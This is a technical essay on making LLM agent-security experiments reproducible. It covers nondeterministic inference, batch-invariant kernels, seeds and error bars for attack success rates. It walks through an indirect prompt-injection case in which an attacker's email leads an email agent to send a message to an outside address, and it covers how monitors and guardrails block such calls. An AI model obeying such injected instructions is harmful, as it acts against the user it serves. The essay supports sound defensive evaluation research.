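# Reproducibility of LLM agent-security experiments: seeded simulation and what it can validate

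## Agent-security experiments and the four ways to run them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses which tools to use on a user's behalf. It can read a mailbox, search a calendar or pay a bill, and each step depends on what the last tool returned. An agent-security experiment measures how often an attacker can turn those tools against the user, and how much a defence helps. Such experiments are hard to repeat exactly because many use a hosted model, which the experimenter reaches through a provider's API without control over its weights or serving software. The same request can return different answers, and the provider may later change or withdraw the model. Researchers run these experiments in several ways, from making fresh calls to the hosted model to replacing it with a small program.

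Most of these experiments study prompt injection, which is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and has no formal means of telling them apart. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing agents, describes the attack as inserting malicious instructions into third-party data that the agent's tools process. This is the indirect form; in the direct form, the user tries to override the model's instructions.

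### One test case, from request to verdict

In a simple example, an email agent has two tools, one that reads the inbox and one that sends a message. The user asks for a summary of the two newest emails. The second email comes from an attacker who writes like a colleague in a hurry and wants the agent to send the word "confirmation" to an outside address. Apart from the reading tool, the case follows the first level of *LLMail-Inject*, a public contest with 839 participants (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). A harness is the program that runs the test cases, passes messages between the model and the tools, and records the results. It takes this case through five steps.

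1. The harness fills the mailbox, attacker's email included, and gives the model the user's request with a description of both tools.
2. The model replies with a call to the reading tool. The harness runs the tool and returns the two emails, so the attacker's text is now part of the model's input.
3. The model replies again. It either writes the summary or proposes a call to the sending tool with the attacker's address and text.
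4. A monitor, a deterministic program outside the model, checks the proposed call. It might compare the recipient with a list of addresses that the user has approved, and refuse.
5. If nothing blocks the call, the harness carries it out. A scorer then checks whether the message went to the attacker's address, and the harness records a verdict.

The monitor is one kind of defence. A guardrail is another and, unlike the monitor, relies on a model's behaviour. In this case, it would act before step 4. It could be a warning in the prompt against following instructions inside emails, or a second model that scans each email for attacks.

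The verdict has three possible values: the attack succeeded, it failed, or the harness could not measure it, for example because a provider's server never answered. *Visible Reasoning and Indirect Prompt-Injection Monitorability Across English, Tamil, and Tanglish* (2026) marks such cases as unavailable, without retrying them or counting them as wrong answers, so one of its test conditions has 24 measured attacks and the other has 23.

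Two rates summarise many verdicts. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of measured cases in which the attacker's goal was carried out. The obedience rate is the share in which the model proposes the attacker's action, even if a defence then blocks it. In the first phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues counted about 371,000 submissions. Roughly 24,400 produced a call to send a message with the right address and text, but detectors had flagged about 21,400 of those, leaving about 3,000 complete successes. The obedience rate was therefore near 6.6%, and the ASR was 0.8%. A low ASR can mean either that the model rarely proposed the attacker's action or that a defence usually blocked it.

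### The parts that can vary

Six parts of the experiment can change between runs: the model, the tools, the attack generator, the defence, the scorer and the harness.

A model's name does not always identify which model answered. One name can cover several snapshots (dated versions) or several levels of quantization (rounding a model's weights to save memory), as Evertz, Risse and colleagues point out in *Chasing Shadows*, their survey of pitfalls in LLM security research.

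An agent's tools may connect to real services or to a simulated environment that stands in for them. In the AgentDojo framework, the inbox, calendar and cloud drive are objects in a program's memory, filled with dummy data. *LivePI* (2026) instead delivers the attacker's email to a Gmail inbox that the agent monitors.

An attack generator in AgentDojo is a function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder in the environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that these placeholders sit where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. A fixed template gives the same text every time, but the text varies when a language model or a human contestant writes the attacks. The list of cases can also change. Debenedetti and colleagues paired user tasks with attacker goals to get 629 security cases,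 while the 2026 description of AgentDojo gives over 900 combinations, so a score means little without a version number.

Changing several parts of a defence at once makes it hard to separate their effects. Between the two phases of the LLMail-Inject contest, the organisers updated a text classifier, added newer detector models, rewrote the prompt of an LLM judge and introduced three further measures. They say they cannot tell how much each change contributed to the lower attack success rate.

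Results can vary by scorer even after the runs are finished. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) applied two scorers to the same 14,560 runs. One counted 819 full successes and 298 cases of partial compliance, while the other counted 772 and 1,060. AgentDojo avoids some of this variation by using a deterministic function that checks the state of the environment after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues also chose this method for security, because an injected instruction good enough to fool the agent might also fool an LLM judge.

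That leaves the harness, which affects what the model does. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that the wording of the tool descriptions and the order in which the harness lists the tools influence which tool a model picks. The harness's time limits and retry rules determine which cases count as measured.

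### Temperature, sampling and the meanings of "seed"

A language model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. The decoder, the software that picks the tokens, converts the scores into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the highest score dominates:

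$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents behave differently across runs, describes the choice of the next token as a lookup on a line from 0 to 1. Each token has a segment of the line whose length equals its probability. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains it.

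Suppose the email agent has read the attacker's message and only two next tokens are plausible: one that begins the summary, with score 2, and one that begins a call to the sending tool, with score 1. At $T=1$ their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If random draws from 0 to 0.73 select the summary and higher draws select the call, a draw of 0.80 starts the attacker's call. At $T=0.5$ the summary's probability rises to 0.88, so the same draw starts a harmless summary. The chosen token joins the input for the next step, so one draw can change the rest of the run, including the verdict.

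At $T=0$ the formula would divide by zero, so software usually uses greedy decoding instead, which always takes the highest-scoring token and draws no random numbers. A hosted model's output can still change at temperature 0, because the way a server computes the scores can shift them slightly.

The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. A seed is the number that sets this state, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. An agent-security experiment can contain several such generators, and papers use the word "seed" for the number that starts any of them.

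- The token-sampling seed governs the draws just described. Some APIs accept one. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) consistent output" in return, as Baltes and colleagues report. The Tamil and Tanglish study set this seed to 1,729 along with temperature 0, where a greedy decoder would have no use for it.
- A case-selection seed decides which test cases enter the experiment, for instance which 100 of AgentDojo's 629.
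- The harness may need a seed for its own randomness. In LLMail-Inject the organisers added a random suffix to the name of the sending tool so that contestants could not guess it, and one of their defences marked off the emails with delimiters that also carried a random suffix. Both strings can end up in the model's input.
- A simulator's seed governs the draws of a program that stands in for the model.

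Fixing one of these seeds does not fix the others, so "We used seed 42" is almost uninformative unless the authors specify the generator. Abdelnabi and colleagues also use "seed" in a fifth sense, for a human-written attack that another model paraphrases into new ones.

### Four ways to run the case

Hydari and Iqbal write one round of an agent's work as a chain:

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

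Here $S_r$ is everything available to the agent at round $r$, $Y_r$ is the text the model generates, $A_r$ is the action the harness parses from that text, and $O_r$ is what the tool returns. In the decisive round of the email case, $S_r$ contains the attacker's email and $A_r$ is either a summary or a call to the sending tool. The four ways of running the case differ in how they produce $Y_r$ and $A_r$.

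In a live run, the harness sends the request to a hosted model and uses the response. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran AgentDojo this way on 13 models from six providers, all at temperature zero. The experimenter controls only the settings that the API exposes.

A deterministic self-hosted run uses an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on a server set up so that identical requests give identical outputs. Hydari and Iqbal argue by induction that this is possible even with sampling. If two copies of a model have the same text and the same random-number generator state, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and choose the same token, so they also have the same text at the next step. This argument requires equal texts to produce exactly equal scores, which an ordinary server does not guarantee.

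A replayed run uses model responses stored from earlier calls. The harness looks up the stored response $Y_r$ instead of calling the model, while the parser, monitor and scorer run again. The stored response applies only if the request matches the one that produced it.

A simulated run has no language model in it. A behavioural simulator draws the model's decisions from stated rules or probabilities, and it can produce $A_r$ directly, without generating text. If the rule gives the attacker's email a 30% chance of success, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and proposes the attacker's call if the number is below 0.3. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, a logistic (S-shaped) curve for obedience across levels of attack, and an assumed guardrail strength.

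| Kind of run | What is real | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Live | The hosted model, answering now | The request and the visible settings |
| Deterministic self-hosted | An open-weight model, often a different one from the model in deployment | Weights, serving software, numerical computation, token-sampling seed |
| Replayed | Responses that a model gave in the past | Every stored response |
| Simulated | The harness, and any monitor that runs inside it | The behavioural rules and the simulator's seed |

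The choice between real and simulated tools is separate from the choice of how to run the model. Most AgentDojo results come from live runs in a simulated environment, where hosted models generate new answers but the inbox exists only in memory. "Simulated" in a paper's abstract may therefore refer to the inbox, the model or both. "Replay" is also ambiguous. Abdelnabi and colleagues "replayed" their contestants' attacks on newer models by sending the old emails to those models and collecting new answers, so these were live runs with stored attacks.

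### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Saying that an experiment "reproduces" can mean three things, which the Association for Computing Machinery's *Artifact Review and Badging* distinguishes by who does the work and with what. Repeatability means that researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. Reproducibility means that an independent group gets the same result with the original authors' artefacts (their code, prompts and data). Replicability means that an independent group gets the same result with artefacts it built itself.

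In the email case, the authors repeat their experiment when they run the harness again and every verdict matches. A second laboratory reproduces it by downloading the harness and the attack emails and getting the same ASR. A third laboratory replicates the finding, which doesn't require identical verdicts, by writing its own email agent and attacks and also finding that the monitor stops calls that a warning in the prompt fails to prevent.

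ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the definitions of "replicated" and "reproduced" to match other sciences, so a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means what "Results Reproduced" means today. The document also requires agreement "with stated precision" over multiple trials. A live experiment can therefore count as reproduced even if some individual verdicts flip, provided the ASR falls within the stated margin.

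The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines the terms slightly differently. Reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions, and in many cases the results are expected to agree nearly bit for bit. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collect their own data, and it is a matter of degree. The National Academies also define generalizability, which is how far a result carries over to other contexts or populations. For the email agent, those would be other models, tools or attackers.

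Sometimes only part of an experiment can be reproduced. One of the LLMail-Inject defences was a Microsoft production classifier that the organisers could not release, so they published its output on every submission instead. Outsiders can recompute the contest's statistics from those outputs, but they cannot run the classifier on a new email.

### Verification and validation

A simulated run repeats perfectly once its seed is fixed, which makes it easy to forget that the simulator might be wrong. Simulation research has long divided that worry in two. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, defines verification as making sure that the computer program and its implementation are correct. Validation asks whether the simulation is accurate enough, within the domain where it applies, for its intended use. ("Model" in his tutorial means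 the simulation, not a language model.)

Suppose a simulator is specified so that its email agent obeys a plainly worded attack 30% of the time. The experimenter can verify the program without a language model by drawing 100,000 cases and checking that the agent obeys in about 30,000 of them, that the same seed gives the same verdicts, and that every proposed call passes through the monitor. To validate the simulator, the experimenter has to measure how often the real agent obeys that attack. If the real agent obeys 70% of the time, the simulator is invalid even though the program meets its specification.

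Sargent further distinguishes conceptual from operational validation. Conceptual validation examines the assumptions, for example that a second attack email has the same chance of success as the first, whatever happened before. Operational validation checks whether the simulated ASR is close enough to the measured one. Sargent wants the acceptable difference specified as a number before development of the simulation starts or very early in it. A margin of ten percentage points may be enough for a rough ranking of defences but too wide for estimating the risk of a single deployment, so he ties validity to a particular question and set of conditions. A simulator that is valid for plainly worded attacks on one model may fail for attacks disguised as office chatter, and passing under many conditions does not guarantee that it is valid under untested ones.

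## Why identical requests get different outputs, and how inference is made deterministic

Token scores can shift between identical requests, even at temperature 0, because computers round the results of additions. The order in which a server adds the same numbers therefore affects the total, and that order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Experimenters can remove this variation, with some loss of speed, if they run their own server, but not if they use a hosted model.

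### From text to token scores

Inference is the process of producing text with a trained model. The model turns each token of its input into a hidden vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Hydari and Iqbal describe the last step. The choice of the next token depends on $h$, the hidden vector at the final position of the text. Each token $i$ in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, $w_i$, which stays fixed after training. The token's raw score, or logit, is the sum of the products of matching entries:

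$$z_i = w_{i1}h_1 + w_{i2}h_2 + \dots + w_{id}h_d$$

The temperature formula, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Each logit is a long sum because $d$ is usually in the thousands, and the entries of $h$ also come from long sums in the layers below. In exact arithmetic, the same weights and text would always give the same logits.

### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, illustrates the consequence with a format that keeps three decimal digits. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, which is rounded to 1,250. Each such rounding introduces a small error, and the total error depends on the order in which the numbers are added.

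This can change the email agent's decision. Suppose the logit for starting a harmless summary is the sum of eight terms, one of 10.0 and seven of 0.04, and the computer keeps three significant digits. The exact total is 10.28.

- One processor core adds the terms from left to right. It gets 10.04, which rounds to 10.0, and each later 0.04 disappears in the same way. The total is 10.0.
- Two cores take four terms each. The first core again gets 10.0, but the second adds four terms of 0.04 and gets 0.16. Together they make 10.16, which rounds to 10.2.

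If the logit for starting the attacker's call is 10.1 in both cases, greedy decoding starts the call after the first calculation and the summary after the second. The example exaggerates the rounding error. Real servers keep more digits, so rounding changes a greedy choice only when two logits nearly tie. Adding the same numbers in different orders can still give many different totals. Horace He took four numbers and their negatives, whose exact sum is zero, added them after each of 10,000 shuffles, and got 102 different results.

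### How other users' requests change the order

Language models usually run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. To keep the cores busy, a server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and processes them together. A kernel is a program that performs one operation on the GPU, such as a matrix multiplication.

A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy, so each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so many kernels split each sum among several cores and add the partial results at the end, as in the two-core calculation. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is.

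He argues that the differences in LLM inference do not come from a race between cores, as a popular explanation holds, because the kernels that compute the logits do not normally add results in the order the cores finish. When he multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical down to the last bit. Changing the batch size, however, did change the result. He multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by up to 1,669.25. The inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, and each sum had 4,096 products.

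A server could therefore be deterministic, in that the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, always gives the same outputs. An individual user still can't reliably reproduce an output, because they can't see the other requests in the batch or have them sent again.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such a difference spreads through a text. They ran 350 chat requests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, first one at a time and then with batching, generating 512 tokens for each. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens. But after the first differing token, the number of tokens that matched before the next difference was close to zero for most requests, because the differing token became part of the input for every later step.

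Runs of the same request have more chances to diverge when the output is long. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Small rounding differences in early tokens could lead to a different chain and affect accuracy. Changing the number of GPUs or the GPU version also changed the responses. An agent that reads, reasons and calls tools over many rounds has the same problem, and a different tool call also brings back different data.

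### Why temperature 0 and a seed do not prevent it

Temperature 0 removes random sampling, but the output still depends on the logits the server computes. If the top two nearly tie, a tiny shift can reverse the greedy choice. "Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" reports a test of this with Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. The model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

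A token-sampling seed fixes the random draw but not the token probabilities. In the earlier example, the summary has a logit of 2 and the attacker's call has a logit of 1. At temperature 1, the boundary between their segments is at 0.7311, so a seeded draw of 0.7300 selects the summary. If a different batch size shrinks the gap between the logits from 1 to 0.99, the boundary moves to 0.7291 and the same draw selects the attacker's call.

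How far the boundary moves depends on how undecided the model is. With two candidate tokens, the probability $p$ of the first depends only on the gap $\Delta$ between their logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{d\Delta} = p(1-p)$$

A shift of 0.1 in the gap changes the probability by about 0.025 when $p$ is 0.5, but by only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.99.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, observed this pattern in real models. They ran four open-weight models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of accelerator, three from NVIDIA and one from Huawei. They batched each of ten test questions with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions and repeated each configuration 50 times. They compared token probabilities only up to the point where any run diverged, so that the preceding text was always the same. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout,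 but the probabilities varied most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly varied when they were close to 0 or 1. Larger batches increased the variation, while the choice of model or accelerator made little difference.

In most token choices, one candidate is clearly ahead. Among the ten most likely candidates at each step, about 90% of the probabilities moved by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and roughly 1% moved by as much as 5%. Fu and colleagues suggest that one could estimate a model's exposure to rounding from the token probabilities of a single run instead of many repeated runs. For a security experiment, this would mean that rounding seldom changes the outcome of an attack that the model almost always obeys or almost always ignores, and matters most for borderline attacks. An earlier split in the text can still lead the agent to a different decision point. The measurements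 also cover only 16-bit arithmetic on a single accelerator, so they provide little evidence about a hosted model that runs across many accelerators.

### How often hosted models give different answers

Hosted models show the same problem, although outsiders cannot observe the batches. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent et al., 2025) tested five hosted models configured to be deterministic, running each ten times on eight tasks. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave consistent outputs on every task. The gap between the best and worst possible performance reached 70%. This larger figure is presumably a bound, calculated by picking the most favourable of the ten answers to every question and then the least favourable. It reflects how many answers were unstable, and actual runs would not differ by that much.

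Atıl and colleagues also introduced two measures of agreement. TARr@N is the share of questions for which all N raw outputs are identical, and TARa@N is the share for which all N extracted answers agree. If an agent writes "Here is your summary" in one run and "Here's a summary" in the next, the raw outputs differ, but the extracted answers may still agree. Security experiments need the same distinction, because two different texts can lead to the same tool call and the same verdict.

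Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. They do not define this rate, but it may be the share of responses that match the most common response to the same prompt, since both figures correspond to whole numbers out of each model's 200 responses (117 and 197). The prompts ranged from the capital of France to the first sentence of a mystery novel. All were harmless, because sending jailbreaks would have breached the provider's terms of service. The figures therefore measure how consistent the text was on a small, mixed set of questions, not the share of attacks whose outcome would change. Measuring that share requires running the security cases repeatedly.

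Haiku's high score does not carry over to other prompts. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) generated the same program 50 times with each of five models, apparently at temperature 0, and counted the distinct output files. It did this for three layouts of the program and its tests.

| Model | Tests inline with the code | Tests elsewhere in the same file | Tests in a separate file |
|---|---|---|---|
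| RNJ-1, running locally | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium | 50 | 48 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 3 | 9 |

In the paper's main experiments, which used different prompts, Haiku 4.5 had given identical output every time. A pilot that finds a hosted model deterministic on a few requests is weak evidence that it will be deterministic on the next one. The counts don't distinguish a changed comment from a changed algorithm, so 50 distinct files may not be 50 different programs. The local model's only irregularity was its first run with inline tests, which differed from the other 49. Discarding a warm-up run would have removed it.

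### The controls that providers offer

Some providers have removed the temperature setting these studies relied on. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that the three Claude 5 models it queried accept no sampling parameters, so those queries had to use the provider's defaults. Nobody can repeat Monteuuis and colleagues' temperature-0 test on those models.

*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature, so the study gave it the same task three times. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

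Where a temperature setting exists, setting it to 0 does not guarantee identical outputs. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes Anthropic's warning that at temperature 0 "results will not be fully deterministic", and adds that hosted APIs currently give no guarantee of determinism. It attributes the variation to batching "rather than floating-point non-associativity", but the two causes work together. Batching changes the order of addition, and the order matters only because floating-point addition is not associative.

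OpenAI's promise of "mostly" consistent output for a fixed seed fits this account. Hydari and Iqbal list other factors that a seed usually cannot control in a managed service, including numerical precision, model version and the route a request takes through the provider's machines.

### Batch-invariant kernels

The simplest way to remove the effect of batching is to process one request at a time. This makes inference deterministic, as Gond and colleagues note, but it wastes most of the GPU's capacity. Another option is to calculate with more digits. Fu and colleagues report that 32-bit numbers give more stable results than 16-bit ones but use twice the memory. The extra digits reduce rounding errors but don't eliminate them.

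He's solution keeps the batches and fixes the order of addition. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a given request in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations in a typical language model need such a kernel because they contain long sums.

1. Normalisation rescales each hidden vector by a value that depends on all its entries. The batch-invariant version gives each vector to one core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle.
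2. Matrix multiplication does most of the model's work. Libraries normally contain several kernel configurations and switch between them as the batch changes. The batch-invariant version uses one configuration for all batch sizes. In He's test it lost about 20% of the speed of NVIDIA's standard library.
3. Attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones, is the hardest. Its sums run over the preceding text, which can be long, so splitting them among cores is often unavoidable. The usual method chooses the number of pieces according to the available work. He fixes the size of the pieces instead. A text of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232, where the usual method might make four pieces of 250 on one occasion and some other number on the next.

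Attention also needs a consistent layout of its stored data. Servers keep intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key–value cache to avoid recomputing them. If a kernel adds up the cached and new parts separately, the order of addition depends on how much of the text was already cached. He's version puts the new values into the cache first, then processes all the values in the same way.

With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. He measured the slowdown on Qwen-3-8B, which is much smaller than the 235-billion-parameter model that produced the 80 texts. Generating 1,000 outputs of around 100 tokens each on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard version of vLLM, an open-source serving program. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and an improved attention kernel reduced that to 42, about 60% longer than the standard version.

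LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, another open-source serving program, in the same month. Gond and colleagues later tested this mode with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight workloads of 4,096 requests and found that it reduced throughput (tokens processed per second) by 24% to 36%. They found a larger slowdown in matrix multiplication alone, where He's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard library. They were arguing for a rival method, and they acknowledge that further work could speed up the kernels.

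Identical logits are enough at temperature 0. At higher temperatures, the random draws must also stay the same, and the standard sampling function in PyTorch, the software library underneath these programs, does not guarantee this for requests in a batch. SGLang's replacement computes a random number $g_i$ for every token from the request's seed and picks the token with the largest value of

$$\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i$$

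When the $g_i$ follow a Gumbel distribution, this rule selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The same input and seed then give the same token, whatever else is in the batch.

### Decoding, verifying and rolling back

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, including those that don't require repeatable output. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server produced 845 tokens per second with ten ordinary requests and 931 with eleven. When the eleventh request instead required deterministic output, SGLang had to run the whole batch through the slower kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

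LLM-42 instead generates text quickly with the standard kernels and checks it afterwards. This works because most tokens come out the same at any batch size, as the 350 chat requests showed, and because most standard kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape, meaning the same number of tokens. A check that always processes the same number of tokens is therefore deterministic without any new matrix-multiplication kernel.

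With a window of four tokens, the procedure works as follows.

1. The server processes the prompt without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts. This makes the first output token, $T_0$, deterministic.
2. The standard kernels, working in whatever batch the traffic produces, propose the next three tokens.
3. The verifier feeds $T_0$ and the three proposals through the same model in one pass of fixed size. For each position, it computes which token should come next.
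4. If all three proposals match, the server accepts them along with a fourth token, which the verifier has computed from the last one.
5. If only the first proposal matches, the server keeps it, takes the verifier's token for the second position and discards the rest. Normal generation resumes from there.

In both cases, the server also overwrites the cached intermediate results with those from the verifier. Otherwise a tiny difference could remain in the cache and change a later token, even if all earlier tokens matched. If fewer than four tokens remain at the end of a text, the server pads the window with dummy tokens to keep its size constant. Every check yields at least one new token, so the procedure cannot get stuck.

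Longer windows take less time to check per token, but a mismatch in one throws away more work. Checking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token in very small windows and 0.05 milliseconds in windows of 512 tokens. Gond and colleagues found that the server had to regenerate about 7% of tokens with windows of 32 and 46% with windows of 256. They solve this by checking short windows from several requests in a single pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

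LLM-42 processed the mixed batch of eleven requests at 911 tokens per second, close to the rate without determinism. That advantage matters most to a company whose server handles a few audits among ordinary traffic. A security experiment needs determinism for every request, and in that case LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of the eight workloads and 6% slower on the other. An experimenter could therefore reasonably choose whichever is easier to install. Even a loss of a third of the throughput is modest for a benchmark of a few hundred cases that would otherwise need many repetitions to show whether a difference is real.

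### What deterministic inference leaves open

All these methods require control of the server. A customer of a hosted model cannot replace its kernels, and a provider that replaced them would slow down every request unless it adopted something like LLM-42. Experimenters therefore use open-weight models, which may respond to attacks quite differently from the hosted model a company has deployed.

Guaranteeing identical outputs also requires fixing the server's hardware and software. He warns that a different GPU or version of PyTorch can give different numbers, even though each setup gives consistent results on its own. When a model is spread over several GPUs, they must also add up their partial results. One common method, which passes the results around a ring, adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. Gond and colleagues recommend other methods with fixed settings.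 A laboratory can thus repeat its own run exactly while a second laboratory, using the same weights and code on newer hardware, gets different texts. A deterministic server guarantees the same output only for the same input, so any change the harness makes to a prompt can still change the verdict.

A more basic limitation is that a deterministic run returns one output where deployed users may receive many. Suppose each of ten attacks on the email agent has a 30% chance of making it start the attacker's call instead of a summary, and that this first token determines whether the attack succeeds. Users who sample at temperature 1 will see about three of the ten attacks succeed. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely option, here the summary, so a repeatable experiment at temperature 0 will measure an obedience rate of zero. If the chance were 60%, the measured rate would be 100%.

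Didenko and colleagues cite a related warning from the statistician Miller, who argues that temperature 0 can bias an estimate or shift its variance into a form that repetition cannot reduce. In his true/false example, the questions' chances of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. Repeated sampling estimates these chances, but temperature 0 rounds each one to 0 or 1, which raises the variance to 1/4. For 100 independently chosen attacks with the same spread of success chances, the standard error of the ASR would be about 2.9 percentage points after many repetitions at temperature 1, and 5 points at temperature 0 regardless of the number of repetitions.

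Deterministic inference does not require temperature 0. With seeded sampling, an experimenter can run each attack with 100 different seeds at the temperature used in deployment. Each run can be repeated exactly, and together the runs estimate how often the attack succeeds. The estimate applies to the open-weight model with those settings. Applying it to a hosted model would require evidence that the same attacks succeed at similar rates on both models.

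## Repeated live runs, error bars and changing model versions

Experimenters cannot make a hosted model deterministic, but they can run each test case several times and report how much the results vary. The error bar depends on the number of cases and runs per case, and extra runs cannot make up for having too few cases. Error bars also do not account for changes the provider makes to the model.

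### The variance of an attack success rate

Suppose an experiment has $N$ attack emails and the harness runs each one $K$ times. Email $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each run, and $s_i$ is the share of its $K$ runs that succeed. The ASR is the average of the $N$ shares.

For a given email, a single attempt has variance $p_i(1-p_i)$, like the toss of a biased coin, and averaging $K$ independent attempts divides this by $K$. The emails also differ from one another, so $p$ itself has a variance, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$. These variances add up (the law of total variance), and averaging over $N$ independently chosen emails divides the sum by $N$:

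$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\text{mean of } p(1-p)}{K}\right)$$

Miller (2024) derives this formula for scores of any kind in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The version here is for success-or-failure verdicts. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

For example, if half the attack emails in a large population have $p=0.6$ and the other half have $p=0$, the true ASR is 30%, $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is 0.09 and the mean of $p(1-p)$ is 0.12.

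| Emails | Attempts per email | Total runs | Standard error of the ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

Running 1,000 different emails therefore gives a much better estimate than using some of those runs to repeat emails. Repeats help most when the success probabilities are spread out between 0 and 1. In Miller's example of an even spread, two attempts per case cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

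The term $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ applies when the test cases are a sample and the conclusion is about the larger population they came from, such as all emails that an attacker of this kind might write. It drops out when the conclusion is only about the test cases. Someone who reruns the same 100 emails to check whether a provider has changed its model needs only the second term, which gives a standard error of 1.1 points with ten attempts per email. Few security benchmarks are random samples, because their designers choose the attacks by hand, so the larger error bar that includes $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is a rough guide to how far the result might carry over to similar attacks.

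A common mistake, which Miller warns against, is to pool ten attempts at each of 100 emails as if they were 1,000 independent trials. In this example, that gives a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 3.2. The sample variance of the 100 shares $s_i$, divided by 100, estimates the squared standard error correctly and doesn't require knowing any $p_i$. Didenko and colleagues cite an equivalent correction from survey statistics, which multiplies the pooled variance by $1+\rho(K-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two attempts at the same case. Here $\rho$ is 0.43, so the pooled variance is too small by a factor of 4.9.

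Different cases can also be related, for example when ten emails paraphrase one attack, or when a benchmark pairs each user task with several attacker goals. The standard error calculation should then treat each group of related cases as a cluster. When Miller did this for a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Most security experiments compare conditions, such as an agent with and without a guardrail. If both conditions use the same emails, one can subtract each email's success rate in one condition from its rate in the other and compute the standard error from these differences. Suppose a guardrail halves every email's chance of success, so the ASR falls from 30% to 15%. With 100 emails and ten attempts per email in each condition, treating the conditions as separate experiments gives a standard error of 3.7 points for the 15-point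 difference, while pairing them by email gives 2.1 points. Pairing requires no extra runs, and it reduces the standard error whenever the same emails tend to be the dangerous ones in both conditions.

### Intervals, sample sizes and zero successes

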